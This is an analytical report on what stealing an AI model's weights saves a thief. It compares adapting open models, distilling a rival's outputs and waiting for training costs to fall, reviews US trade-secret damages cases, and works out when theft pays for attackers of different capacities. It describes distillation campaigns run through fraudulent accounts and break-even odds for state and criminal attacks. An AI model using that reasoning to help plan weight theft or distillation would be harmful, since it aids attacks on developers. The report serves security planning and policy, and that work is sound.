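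A thief that also takes the code and recipes avoids the same $800 million now and does not have to pay for the common research later. It builds the third model for $400 million, as the owner would, and saves $800 million over the two models. It might save up to another $100 million if the stolen files include early work on the third model. Gaps in the files, or staff less skilled than the owner's, would reduce the saving.

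A rival laboratory that has already done equivalent common research would save only $200 million by stealing the second model's weights. Stealing the code as well adds little unless the owner has found something the rival missed.

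## What would it cost the thief to get an equivalent model another way?

Stealing the second model's weights spared the newcomer $800 million only because the newcomer had no cheaper way to get such a model. Most thieves have alternatives. They can adapt a model whose weights are free to download, train on the outputs of a rival's model, build a model themselves, or wait for prices to fall. The theft saves a thief the price of the cheapest route that it would have accepted:

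avoided cost = cost of the cheapest route that meets the thief's needs, including the cost of any delay

A thief also can't save more than it would have been willing to pay for a model. If a criminal gang would have spent at most $5 million on a model, stealing one that cost $500 million to train is worth at most $5 million to the gang.

The table compares ways to get a model whose final training run cost $500 million, about what Epoch estimates for Grok 4. The calculations are rough, and the rest of the section explains them.

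| Route | Rough cost | Capability reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapt a free model | From a few hundred thousand dollars | Four to eight months behind the best models |
| Distil from a rival's model | From about $1 million on top of a free model; $80–170 million for a new one | Close on the skills copied, weaker elsewhere |
| Build now | $500 million with the recipe; perhaps $2–4 billion without it | The same |
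| Wait a year, then build | $31–167 million with the recipe | The same, a year late |

### Adapting a free model

Open-weight models are free to download, and further training can be cheap. DeepSeek's R1 stage, for example, used $294,000 of chip time. Whether a thief could get an equivalent model this way depends mainly on how far the free models lag behind the best ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The test is lenient, because the open model only had to beat the older one in 5% of simulated reruns of the benchmark data. When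 Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released November 2025). The average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

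The true lag may be longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. The post also mentions that testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version and make the gap look larger than it is.

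The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Free models can still do a lot. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (jobs that take a model many steps) behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

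A thief who would accept a model four to eight months behind therefore saves very little by stealing a better one. But a thief who needs the best model probably can't get an equivalent by training an open model a little further. If a few hundred thousand dollars were enough, its developers would presumably have spent it themselves.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation can copy more recent capabilities if the distiller can use the target model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but it gives no dollar figure.

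Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, costing $1 million at an assumed price of $10 per million. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so one training pass through those 100 billion tokens with a model of that size would take about 18,000 chip-hours, or $36,000 at $2 an hour. These rough figures leave out staff, failed attempts and the cost of running thousands of fake accounts. They also assume that the distiller starts from an existing model, which it could download for free.

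Much less data can be enough. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with about 4 billion tokens. Their scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) show how much the size of the copy matters:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
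| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored within five points of R1 on MATH, but even the largest distilled model was more than nine points behind R1 on the science questions. Using MATH alone to value R1's weights would make distillation look like an almost perfect substitute for stealing them.

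Epoch guesses that, across a wider range of abilities, distillation cuts the compute needed by several times, but probably not by ten, and it calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although small models tend to do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. The largest saving comes from an early model, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT while using 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. BERT was tiny by current standards, though, so DistilBERT is a weak guide to a $500 million model.

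If distillation makes a new model three to six times cheaper to train, a $500 million run would cost $83 million to $167 million. Epoch doubts that copied answers alone can teach a model to reason well in many settings, so the distiller would probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning.

Distillation has recently become harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. A distiller that previously collected 100 billion tokens would now get 1 to 10 billion. The upper end of that range is still more than DeepSeek used to distil R1, so a 90% cut might not stop a well-chosen campaign, though a 99% cut might. The figure probably excludes distillation that Anthropic fails to detect. It also covers only Claude, and a distiller can turn to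 another company's model.

### Whether imitators can skip the experiments

Building the model at full scale would cost a thief $500 million with the recipe and more without it. If the $500 million final run made up the same share of computing costs as final runs do at MiniMax, the total would be about $2.2 billion. At Z.ai's share, it would be about $4.1 billion. These totals are probably too high for a single model because they are based on company-wide shares.

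Denain and Wu reason that if followers can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders, they should put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits this reasoning, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's and does not clearly fit.

Denain and Wu add that MiniMax's high share is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the company distilled Claude on a large scale. This is weak evidence because MiniMax's spending figures end in September 2025, and much of the copying may have come later. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had caught the campaign while it was still under way. The evidence on Z.ai has the same problem. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic accuses Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, but that model came out about a year after the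 period that Z.ai's share covers.

Training shares also don't show how large the budgets were. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computing other than final runs, against roughly $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax. OpenAI's final runs also cost about 15 to 18 times as much as theirs, and its models were better, so it is hard to tell how much the followers saved by copying and how much by attempting less.

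In its essay on whether imitators can keep up, Epoch doubts that copying ideas closes a large gap. Even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. Epoch also points out that leading companies learn from their followers, by reading their papers and hiring their researchers.

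Developers have sometimes imitated a new model quickly. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure model, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, with little public information about how AlphaFold 2 worked. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and by Epoch's estimates it used about half as much compute. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

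These cases suggest that imitators avoid some of the search, but not that they can go straight to the final run. A thief without the recipe would probably have to spend at least twice the price of the final run on computing, and possibly several times that price.

### Waiting for the price to fall

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper as methods improve. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, and the price of compute stays the same, then:

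cost after t years = today's cost ÷ gᵗ

For a $500 million run, this gives:

| Yearly factor (g) | Cost after 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time for the cost to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $347 million | $167 million | $56 million | 7.6 months |
| 6 | $275 million | $83 million | $14 million | 4.6 months |
| 16 | $198 million | $31 million | $2 million | 3 months |

Chips also improve, so the cost in dollars falls faster than the amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year. With g = 3, the dollar cost falls 3.9-fold in a year, to about $128 million. The formula covers only the final run. The cost of the experiments presumably falls too, as successful methods become public, but there are no good measurements of how fast.

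The lowest rate in the table comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' summary of the trend from 2012 to 2023. The middle one is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a US non-profit that works on AI risk. Its median result is 16-fold and its weighted average is about 60-fold. At 60-fold, the $500 million run would cost about $8 million after one year.

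### Why the rates differ so much

The threefold rate mainly reflects pre-training. It leaves out most of the recent progress in post-training, including the methods behind reasoning models, so it is probably too low for a thief who can use those methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers newer models and uses this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). The study estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average k is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a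 factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result is very sensitive to k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a rate of about 4, using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and the estimates range from 1 to 50. The central rate is also higher, about 9, when the study follows the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models. The study excludes distilled models because their training compute understates what went into them.

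MIRI's estimate uses a simpler method. It groups models into levels by their scores on a widely used index of benchmarks. For each level, it fits a line to the models that set a new record for the least training compute, to measure how fast the record fell. Most of these lines are fitted to only a few models. One level gives a rate of about 2-fold a year, and another gives about 30,000-fold. The author does not take the results at face value and expects about 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

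A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed both and still got a median of 16, although the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but still argued that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, and that reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. A replacement that is cheap for the thief to train may therefore be expensive to run. Still, the commenter agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and predicted that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

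MIRI's rate is also higher because it measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls for others. Their costs fall partly through distillation and partly because the leader has shown that the capability is possible. Rates for progress at the frontier leave out much of that help.

Epoch's own best guess, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Epoch is uneasy about what such rates imply over long periods, because tenfold a year would mean a millionfold improvement in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not that different. It thinks much of the progress came from better training data, and some from methods that help more as models get larger. In one experiment it describes, the now-standard transformer design needed 6 times less compute than an older design at a small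 scale, and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger.

For a model already on the market, a rate between sixfold and sixteenfold seems reasonable over the first year. For an unreleased model, the older threefold rate is a safer assumption, because outsiders can't distil the model or learn from its behaviour. The two-year figures in the table are unreliable, especially the $2 million.

### Released and unreleased models

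The formula describes a smooth decline, but the price can fall suddenly when someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, because the thief can then download it instead of training one. On Epoch's measure, such a model appears four to six months after the original's release, or possibly eight if private tests are a better guide.

Suppose a model cost $500 million to train, and each month without it costs the thief $20 million. If the thief steals the model on the day of release, it avoids a wait of four to eight months for a free equivalent, which saves $80 million to $160 million. If the owner released the model five months ago, the remaining wait is at most about three months, so the theft saves no more than $60 million. If the owner plans to release the model in three months, the wait is seven to eleven months, and the theft saves $140 million to $220 million.

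If no open equivalent is ever likely to appear, for example because the owner plans to keep the model private, the thief has to consider building one. It should wait as long as each extra month lowers the training cost by more than the $20 million the thief loses by waiting. At g = 3, the best time to start is after about nine months, when the run costs about $220 million and the delay has cost $180 million, for a total of about $400 million. At g = 6, the best time is also after about nine months, and the total is about $310 million. Both totals ignore the time the run takes and assume that the thief knows the recipe.

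Interconnects describes a similar pattern among ordinary customers. The cost of a task falls sharply once an openly licensed model can do it, but people still pay for the best closed models, which keep making more valuable tasks possible. The best closed model is worth stealing mainly for those newer tasks, and an unreleased model may do things that no customer can yet buy.

### When the thief can't buy chips

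All these prices assume the thief can get as much computing as it can pay for. Chinese developers often can't, because of American export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in a 2024 interview that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and that money never was. DeepSeek had an interest in criticising the bans, but Epoch also thinks export controls hamper Chinese companies.

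For a thief in that position, what the theft saves is better measured in chip-hours. Epoch estimated 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4. The table shows how long fleets of different sizes would need to do that much work if they did nothing else, and how long they would need after a year of improvements in methods.

| Chips available | Today | A year later, g = 3 | A year later, g = 6 | A year later, g = 16 |
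| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 6.7 months | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 | 2.8 years | 11 months | 5.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 2,048 | 13.7 years | 4.6 years | 2.3 years | 10 months |

A company with 10,000 chips could perhaps raise $500 million, but it could not sensibly start a training run that would take those chips almost three years. Stealing the weights lets it keep using the chips for other work, which may be worth much more than their rental price. Some companies get extra computing through smuggling or foreign cloud services. If that computing cost a hypothetical $6 per chip-hour, the same run would cost about $1.5 billion.

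The gains from waiting may also be smaller for a thief with few chips. Sanderson and colleagues tested several known improvements on two sizes of a very small language model. Some helped at both sizes, and together they had the same effect as up to 3.5 times as much compute. Others made the smaller model worse and only matched the older methods as the model grew. A thief limited to small runs may not benefit from the second kind, so its costs would fall more slowly than the yearly rates imply.

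Distillation is especially attractive to such a thief because the rival's chips generate the training data. Training a V3-sized model on 100 billion tokens takes 18,000 chip-hours, or less than two hours on 10,000 chips. Training a free model on a rival's answers therefore takes very few advanced chips. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale still requires them, which is plausible for a developer that also has to train its own base model and do its own reinforcement learning.

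## How do courts value development costs that a thief avoided?

A thief's savings depend on how else it could have got a model. American courts have spent more time on the earlier question of whether an owner can recover those savings at all if the theft did the owner little harm, and the federal appeals courts disagree. No court appears to have ruled on stolen frontier weights, so the closest cases are about insurance software, health records, radios and aircraft windows.

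### What an owner can recover

Model weights would probably count as a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects almost any kind of information that is valuable because others do not have it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection ends once the information becomes generally known, even if a thief made it public, according to Yoo's 2025 law journal article *Syntel v. TriZetto*. Every state except New York has adopted a version of a similar model law. None of these laws stops a rival from developing the same thing independently.

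An owner who wins under the federal Act can recover its actual loss, usually lost profits, plus any unjust enrichment of the taker that the loss figure does not already cover. A court can instead order a reasonable royalty, the price the two sides would have agreed for a licence, but Yoo cites a count of only four such awards between 2018 and 2022. If the taker acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add exemplary (punitive) damages of up to twice the compensation. The court can also issue an injunction ordering the taker to stop using the secret.

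Avoided development cost is one measure of unjust enrichment, because a company that saves an expense benefits as much as one that receives the same sum. Owners like this measure because it can be large even when nobody has yet made or lost much money from the theft. The table lists five appeals whose outcomes depended on it.

| Case | Appeals court and year | Avoided costs awarded at trial | Harm to the owner | Result on appeal |
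| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic v. Tata | Seventh Circuit, 2020 | $140 million | None | Upheld |
| PPG v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass | Third Circuit, 2022 | $8.8 million | None shown | Upheld |
| Syntel v. TriZetto | Second Circuit, 2023 | $285 million | $8.5 million in lost profits, by its own expert's estimate | Thrown out |
| Motorola v. Hytera | Seventh Circuit, 2024 | Part of $135.8 million | Its secret lost value | Upheld |
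| Computer Sciences v. Tata | Fifth Circuit, 2025 | $56 million | None counted in the award | Upheld |

### The early awards

Epic Systems sells health-record software. An employee of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, got into Epic's systems without permission and took thousands of files. Tata used them to compare Epic's product with its own, then used the comparison to try to win one of Epic's customers and to find gaps in its own software. According to *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues, 2026), Epic presented the cost of researching and developing the stolen information, and Tata's expert said the figure should be 30% to 40% lower because labour costs less in India. The Seventh Circuit upheld $140 million as the cost Tata had avoided, and distinguished this from the cost Epic had incurred.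 If the trial court had reached $140 million by taking off the full 30% to 40%, it would have started from about $200 million to $233 million.

PPG had developed a new plastic for aircraft windows. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass, a Chinese company, obtained a confidential report on it from a former PPG employee and asked PPG's subcontractor to make the same moulds. The subcontractor warned PPG instead. The trial court set damages at $8.8 million, the development costs Jiangsu had avoided, and tripled them to $26.4 million. Jiangsu argued on appeal that it had made no money from the secrets. The Third Circuit agreed but upheld the award because avoiding a cost can also be a benefit. Jiangsu also objected to paying for secrets that an injunction barred it from using, but the court answered that the damages covered its past use and the injunction covered the future.

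### Why the Second Circuit threw out $285 million

TriZetto makes Facets, software that health insurers use to process claims. Syntel was a subcontractor that installed and customised Facets for TriZetto's clients. After the companies fell out, Syntel kept using 104 of TriZetto's trade secrets to compete for this work. TriZetto's damages expert told the jury that Syntel had avoided about $285 million in research and development costs. The jury awarded the full amount and added $570 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $285 million.

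In *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. The TriZetto Grp., Inc* (2023), the Second Circuit agreed that Syntel had taken the secrets but rejected the $285 million. In its view, the proper question was whether the theft had injured TriZetto beyond its lost profits, which the expert put at $8.5 million, and it found that the theft had not. TriZetto still had its secrets, and Facets was worth more than when the theft occurred. Syntel had not built a competing product, and an injunction stopped it from using the secrets again. Syntel had made only $823,899 in profit from the one job at issue. The court wrote that making it pay about 350 times that much would amount to "punitive damages under the guise of compensatory damages".

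The judges limited the ruling to these facts. They said courts might still award avoided costs if a thief had used the secret to develop a competing product, had destroyed the secret's value, or could not be stopped from profiting in the future.

The Second Circuit also noted that TriZetto routinely let other service companies use its materials, often free of charge. If Syntel could have got the same permission, it could have used them lawfully for far less than $285 million. The court did not base its ruling on this point, but it shows how a court can charge a party for an owner's development costs that the party would never have spent itself.

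The case then went back to the trial court. The first jury had also set a royalty of $142 million, half of the avoided costs, under New York law, but the judge rejected it because New York measures damages by the owner's actual loss (Faegre Drinker, *Under New York Law, Trade Secret Damages Must Reflect Plaintiff's Actual Loss*). In June 2025, a second jury awarded nearly $70 million for copyright infringement and trade-secret theft (Moreno, 2025, *$70M Verdict Boosts TriZetto's Trade Secrets Award To $370M*). Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* (2026) describes the award as lost profits, including losses from price erosion, which happens when an owner has to cut its prices to compete with the thief. The judge upheld the award in March 2026 and reduced the punitive damages to about $140 million (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Cognizant's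 Punitive Award in Trade Secrets Case Cut Again*).

The final compensation was about a quarter of the avoided costs and eight times the original estimate of lost profits. An owner's loss can therefore be much harder to measure than its development spending, which is recorded in its accounts.

### Why the Fifth Circuit upheld $56 million

Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), now part of DXC Technology, licensed life-insurance software to the insurer Transamerica. Tata maintained the software for Transamerica and wanted to replace it with its own platform, BaNCS. Tata won a $2.6 billion contract to do so and hired more than 2,200 Transamerica employees, some of whom had worked on CSC's software. CSC discovered the theft when someone mistakenly copied a CSC employee into an email thread in which Tata staff were sharing CSC's source code.

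CSC's expert valued Tata's benefit in two ways, as the $56.2 million in research and design costs it avoided and as the $55.5 million in profits it expected from the secrets. The trial judge awarded the higher figure and added twice as much in exemplary damages, for a total of about $168 million. Because the two estimates were so close, the appeals court did not face the problem in Syntel, where the avoided cost was hundreds of times the profit.

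In *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited*, Tata argued that CSC had suffered no separate harm. Higginson (2025), writing for the Fifth Circuit, replied that the Act does not require any. If a company avoids $1 million in costs by stealing secrets that it continues to use, making it pay $1 million only puts it where it would have been without the theft, while letting it keep the money would give it a windfall.

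Higginson did agree with the Second Circuit that an owner should not be compensated twice. The trial judge had ordered Tata to pay what it would have cost to develop BaNCS without CSC's secrets, and had also banned Tata from using the version it developed with those secrets. But a company that had paid for the development would own the result. The Fifth Circuit therefore left the damages in place and lifted the ban on that version, but still barred Tata from using the secrets themselves.

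On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal (Brittain, 2026, *US Supreme Court rejects Tata challenge to $168 million award*). DXC then collected $213.6 million with interest, according to its *DXC Collects $213,560,494.98 in Landmark IP Theft Case From TCS* (2026). The refusal sets no precedent, and the justices had already declined to hear appeals in the Syntel and Motorola cases.

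### How much the courts really disagree

The Seventh Circuit's position is the least clear. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, used stolen Motorola source code to build a competing digital radio. When the court upheld the award against Hytera in 2024, it agreed in a footnote with the Second Circuit that avoided costs are recoverable when the theft injures the owner beyond its actual loss. Smolowe and colleagues, and the law firm Faegre Drinker, therefore group the two courts together. But the footnote does not rule out recovery without such an injury. The court did not need to decide that question, because it found that Hytera had made Motorola's secret less valuable by using it in a rival product. It had earlier ruled for Epic, which had suffered no economic harm, but that ruling was under Wisconsin law rather than the federal Act.

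By the same reasoning, CSC might well have won in either court, because Tata had used its secrets to develop a competing product. The disagreement matters most when a thief has used a secret only internally, or when the owner catches the thief before any sales. None of the four courts covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, so judges there could follow either approach.

Yoo thinks the Second Circuit was right in principle. An owner is fully compensated if it has recovered its past losses and the thief's profits, the secret has kept its value, and an injunction will reliably prevent further use. Any extra payment is a punishment, which the Act provides for separately. Yoo makes an exception for a foreign company that has already moved copies overseas, where an American court may be unable to enforce its order. The injunction against Tata in the Epic case lasted only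 four years, and the one against Jiangsu covered only the United States, so both companies might have kept benefiting. Yoo suggests that the older awards may therefore be easier to reconcile with Syntel than the Second Circuit's criticism of them implies.

Yoo objects that the ruling weakens deterrence. A thief who keeps the secret safe and leaves every copy within reach of an American court might lose little more than it gained, plus its legal fees. Exemplary damages do not make up the difference, because the cap on them falls along with the compensation. Yoo also describes a thief who tells the owner about the theft and then waits out the three-year limit for bringing a claim. Yoo acknowledges that this risk is theoretical, and the plan would work poorly for a thief with model weights, which would probably be badly out of date after three years. Yoo would prefer that courts award legal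 fees, punitive damages and royalties more often, rather than return to awarding avoided costs in every case.

The Fifth Circuit's reading fits the text of the Act better, since the Act mentions enrichment and does not require a further injury. The Second Circuit's concern about the size of awards is still valid, because a thief that uses a secret for one job and then has to give it back has not gained a benefit equal to the full cost of developing it. Reducing the award where it overlaps with an injunction addresses most of that concern without requiring proof of a separate harm.

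### Whether the figure includes failed research

Neither the Second nor the Fifth Circuit separated spending on failed research from spending on successful work. TriZetto had spent more than $500 million in total on Facets. Its $285 million figure covered research and development from 2004 to 2014 and excluded work that clients had paid for. The Second Circuit noted that the record did not explain these limits. The figure presumably includes some failed research, but nobody calculated how much.

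The trial judge in Syntel told the jury that avoided costs are what Syntel would have spent "to achieve the same result" without the secret. Under that test, the relevant failures are the ones the thief would have had, and the owner's failures are only evidence of how many to expect. The Fifth Circuit similarly asked what Tata would have spent to develop BaNCS without CSC's secrets.

In practice, the figure for avoided development costs depends heavily on the experts each side hires. TriZetto's lawyer reminded the jury that Syntel had offered no alternative to the $285 million figure, and the jury adopted that amount. Tata did not dispute the amount of its enrichment on appeal.

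In criminal cases, the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines lets judges estimate the loss from a stolen trade secret using either the cost of developing it or the reduction in its value that the crime caused. A larger loss leads to a longer recommended sentence. The commentary does not specify whether development costs include abandoned experiments. If a secret has kept its value, the two measures can differ as much as they did in Syntel.

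### An invented theft of model weights

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model's final training run and $5 billion on the whole project. An American rival copies the weights and lets its own engineers use the model for six months. The rival would otherwise have paid for access, so the developer loses $20 million in profit. A court then orders the rival to delete every copy, and inspectors confirm the deletion.

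Under the Second Circuit's approach, because the developer's weights are still secret and still earn money, much as Facets did, the developer would probably recover only the $20 million, plus up to $40 million if the theft was wilful and malicious. The $5 billion and the $500 million would be irrelevant.

The Fifth Circuit's approach would allow a claim for avoided costs, but an injunction would complicate it. In the CSC case, the judges could let Tata keep BaNCS while barring it from using CSC's secrets. With stolen weights, the secret and the product are the same file. A court that awarded the full cost and also ordered the rival to delete the weights would make it pay for a model it could not keep. If the court instead let the rival keep the weights after paying, it would in effect force the developer to sell a licence. Charging only for the six months of use would be more sensible. If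 the model would have been useful for two years and the avoided cost was $500 million, the rival would owe a quarter of that, or $125 million. This is only one way to divide the cost, and no court has approved it for weights.

The result changes if the rival sells a service that runs on the stolen model. The Seventh Circuit's reasoning in Motorola suggests that this would reduce the secret's value, so avoided costs could be available even in a court that requires harm. If the rival publishes the weights, the secret is gone and an injunction cannot restore it. The Second Circuit said that avoided costs might be justified when a theft destroys a secret and there is no reliable way to measure the owner's future lost profits.

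In any of these cases, the developer would still have to justify the figure. Under the jury instruction in Syntel, the measure is what the thief would have spent to achieve the same result. That suggests $500 million or less for a rival laboratory that knew the recipe, and more for a newcomer, unless a cheaper route would have met the newcomer's needs.

Exemplary damages can add up to twice the compensation, so on these figures a court could award at most $1.5 billion if it accepts the cost of the final run and $15 billion if it accepts the total development cost. Few thieves could pay the larger sum. A foreign intelligence agency or a foreign company with no American assets might ignore the judgment, whereas Tata paid the one against it.

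A prosecutor would face the same choice of figures. In the first version of the theft, the sentencing guidelines would let a judge start from either development costs of up to $5 billion or a reduction in value that might be close to zero.

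## Which figure should a developer use when deciding how well to protect its weights?

Courts put a value on a theft after it happens, but a developer has to decide beforehand how much to spend on security. It needs to estimate how much a thief would save, which affects who will attack, and how much a theft would harm the developer and other people, which affects how much protection is worth buying. The cost of making the model can help estimate the thief's savings, but it is a poor guide to the harm.

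### When a theft pays

A theft makes financial sense for the attacker when:

cost of the attempt ÷ chance of success < cost of the cheapest alternative

An attack that costs $10 million and works one time in five costs an average of $50 million per successful theft, so it pays only if the thief would otherwise have spent more than that on an equally useful model.

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions. An OC3 operation has about ten experienced people working for several months, an OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, and an OC5 operation has 1,000 people working for years. The budget for each class is an upper limit for a single operation, and attackers from OC2 upwards also have tools and infrastructure they built earlier.

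The table shows the lowest chance of success at which the theft breaks even, calculated by dividing each budget by each of three possible costs of the alternative: DeepSeek's reported cost for V3's final run ($5.6 million), Epoch's estimate for Grok 4's final run ($500 million) and OpenAI's development compute in 2024 ($5 billion).

| Class | Typical attacker | Budget | Alternative costs $5.6 million | Alternative costs $500 million | Alternative costs $5 billion |
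| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Hobbyist | $1,000 | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| OC2 | Professional hacker working alone | $10,000 | 0.2% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| OC3 | Criminal group or insider | $1 million | 18% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| OC4 | State-sponsored group | $10 million | Never pays | 2% | 0.2% |
| OC5 | Leading state's top priority | $1 billion | Never pays | Never pays | 20% |

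The choice of figure hardly matters when protecting weights against hobbyists and lone professionals. Their attempts cost so little that almost any chance of success would make them worthwhile, so the developer has to make success close to impossible. The same is true of insiders who already have access and may need very little money, though the risk of prison probably deters them more than any comparison of costs.

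The choice of figure matters much more when the attacker is a state. A developer that valued its model at $5.6 million would conclude that no state-sponsored group had a financial reason to steal it. At $500 million, an OC4 operation would be worth its cost with a 2% chance of success. At $5 billion, even a billion-dollar operation could be worth its cost.

However, the table overstates what an attack costs a well-equipped state. RAND notes that states continually develop attack tools and reuse them, so one more attack costs them much less than building the capability from nothing. If an OC5 operation cost a state only an extra $100 million, and the alternative to stealing the weights cost $500 million, the attack would break even at a 20% chance of success.

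States can also try repeatedly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If 100 operations against one developer each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%. But no state would aim them all at one company, and a developer that caught one attempt would improve its defences. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance at theft because AI companies would tighten security afterwards, though he also thinks they may well get many.

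Nobody has published good estimates of a theft's chance of success. RAND asked experts to score 38 techniques from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, but the scores assume an ordinary technology company with basic security, and most techniques are only one step in a theft. If a theft needed four steps that each worked half the time, it would succeed about 6% of the time. That chance would be high enough to justify an OC4 operation if the alternative to theft cost $500 million, but not if it cost $100 million.

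A thief's alternative to stealing the weights often costs much less than the owner's final run. For example, a thief that loses $20 million a month without the model would lose $80 million to $160 million waiting for a free equivalent. An OC4 operation would then need about a 6% to 13% chance of success to be worthwhile. An OC5 operation at full budget wouldn't pay, even if the owner spent $5 billion developing the model.

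Criminals may care more about what they could sell the weights for. A gang that would pay at most $5 million for a model of its own needs at least a 20% chance of success to justify spending $1 million on the theft. Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay $100 million or more, which would make a 1% chance enough. But he doubts that stolen weights are worth that much, since free models may be only a few months behind, a buyer would struggle to make money by selling access, and a buyer would learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. These doubts apply more to a model already on sale than to an unreleased one, which may do things that no free model can.

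### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give the standard economic model of this decision. They start from the expected loss, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss if it happens. The benefit of extra security is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss:

net benefit = (chance of a breach now − chance after spending) × loss − spending

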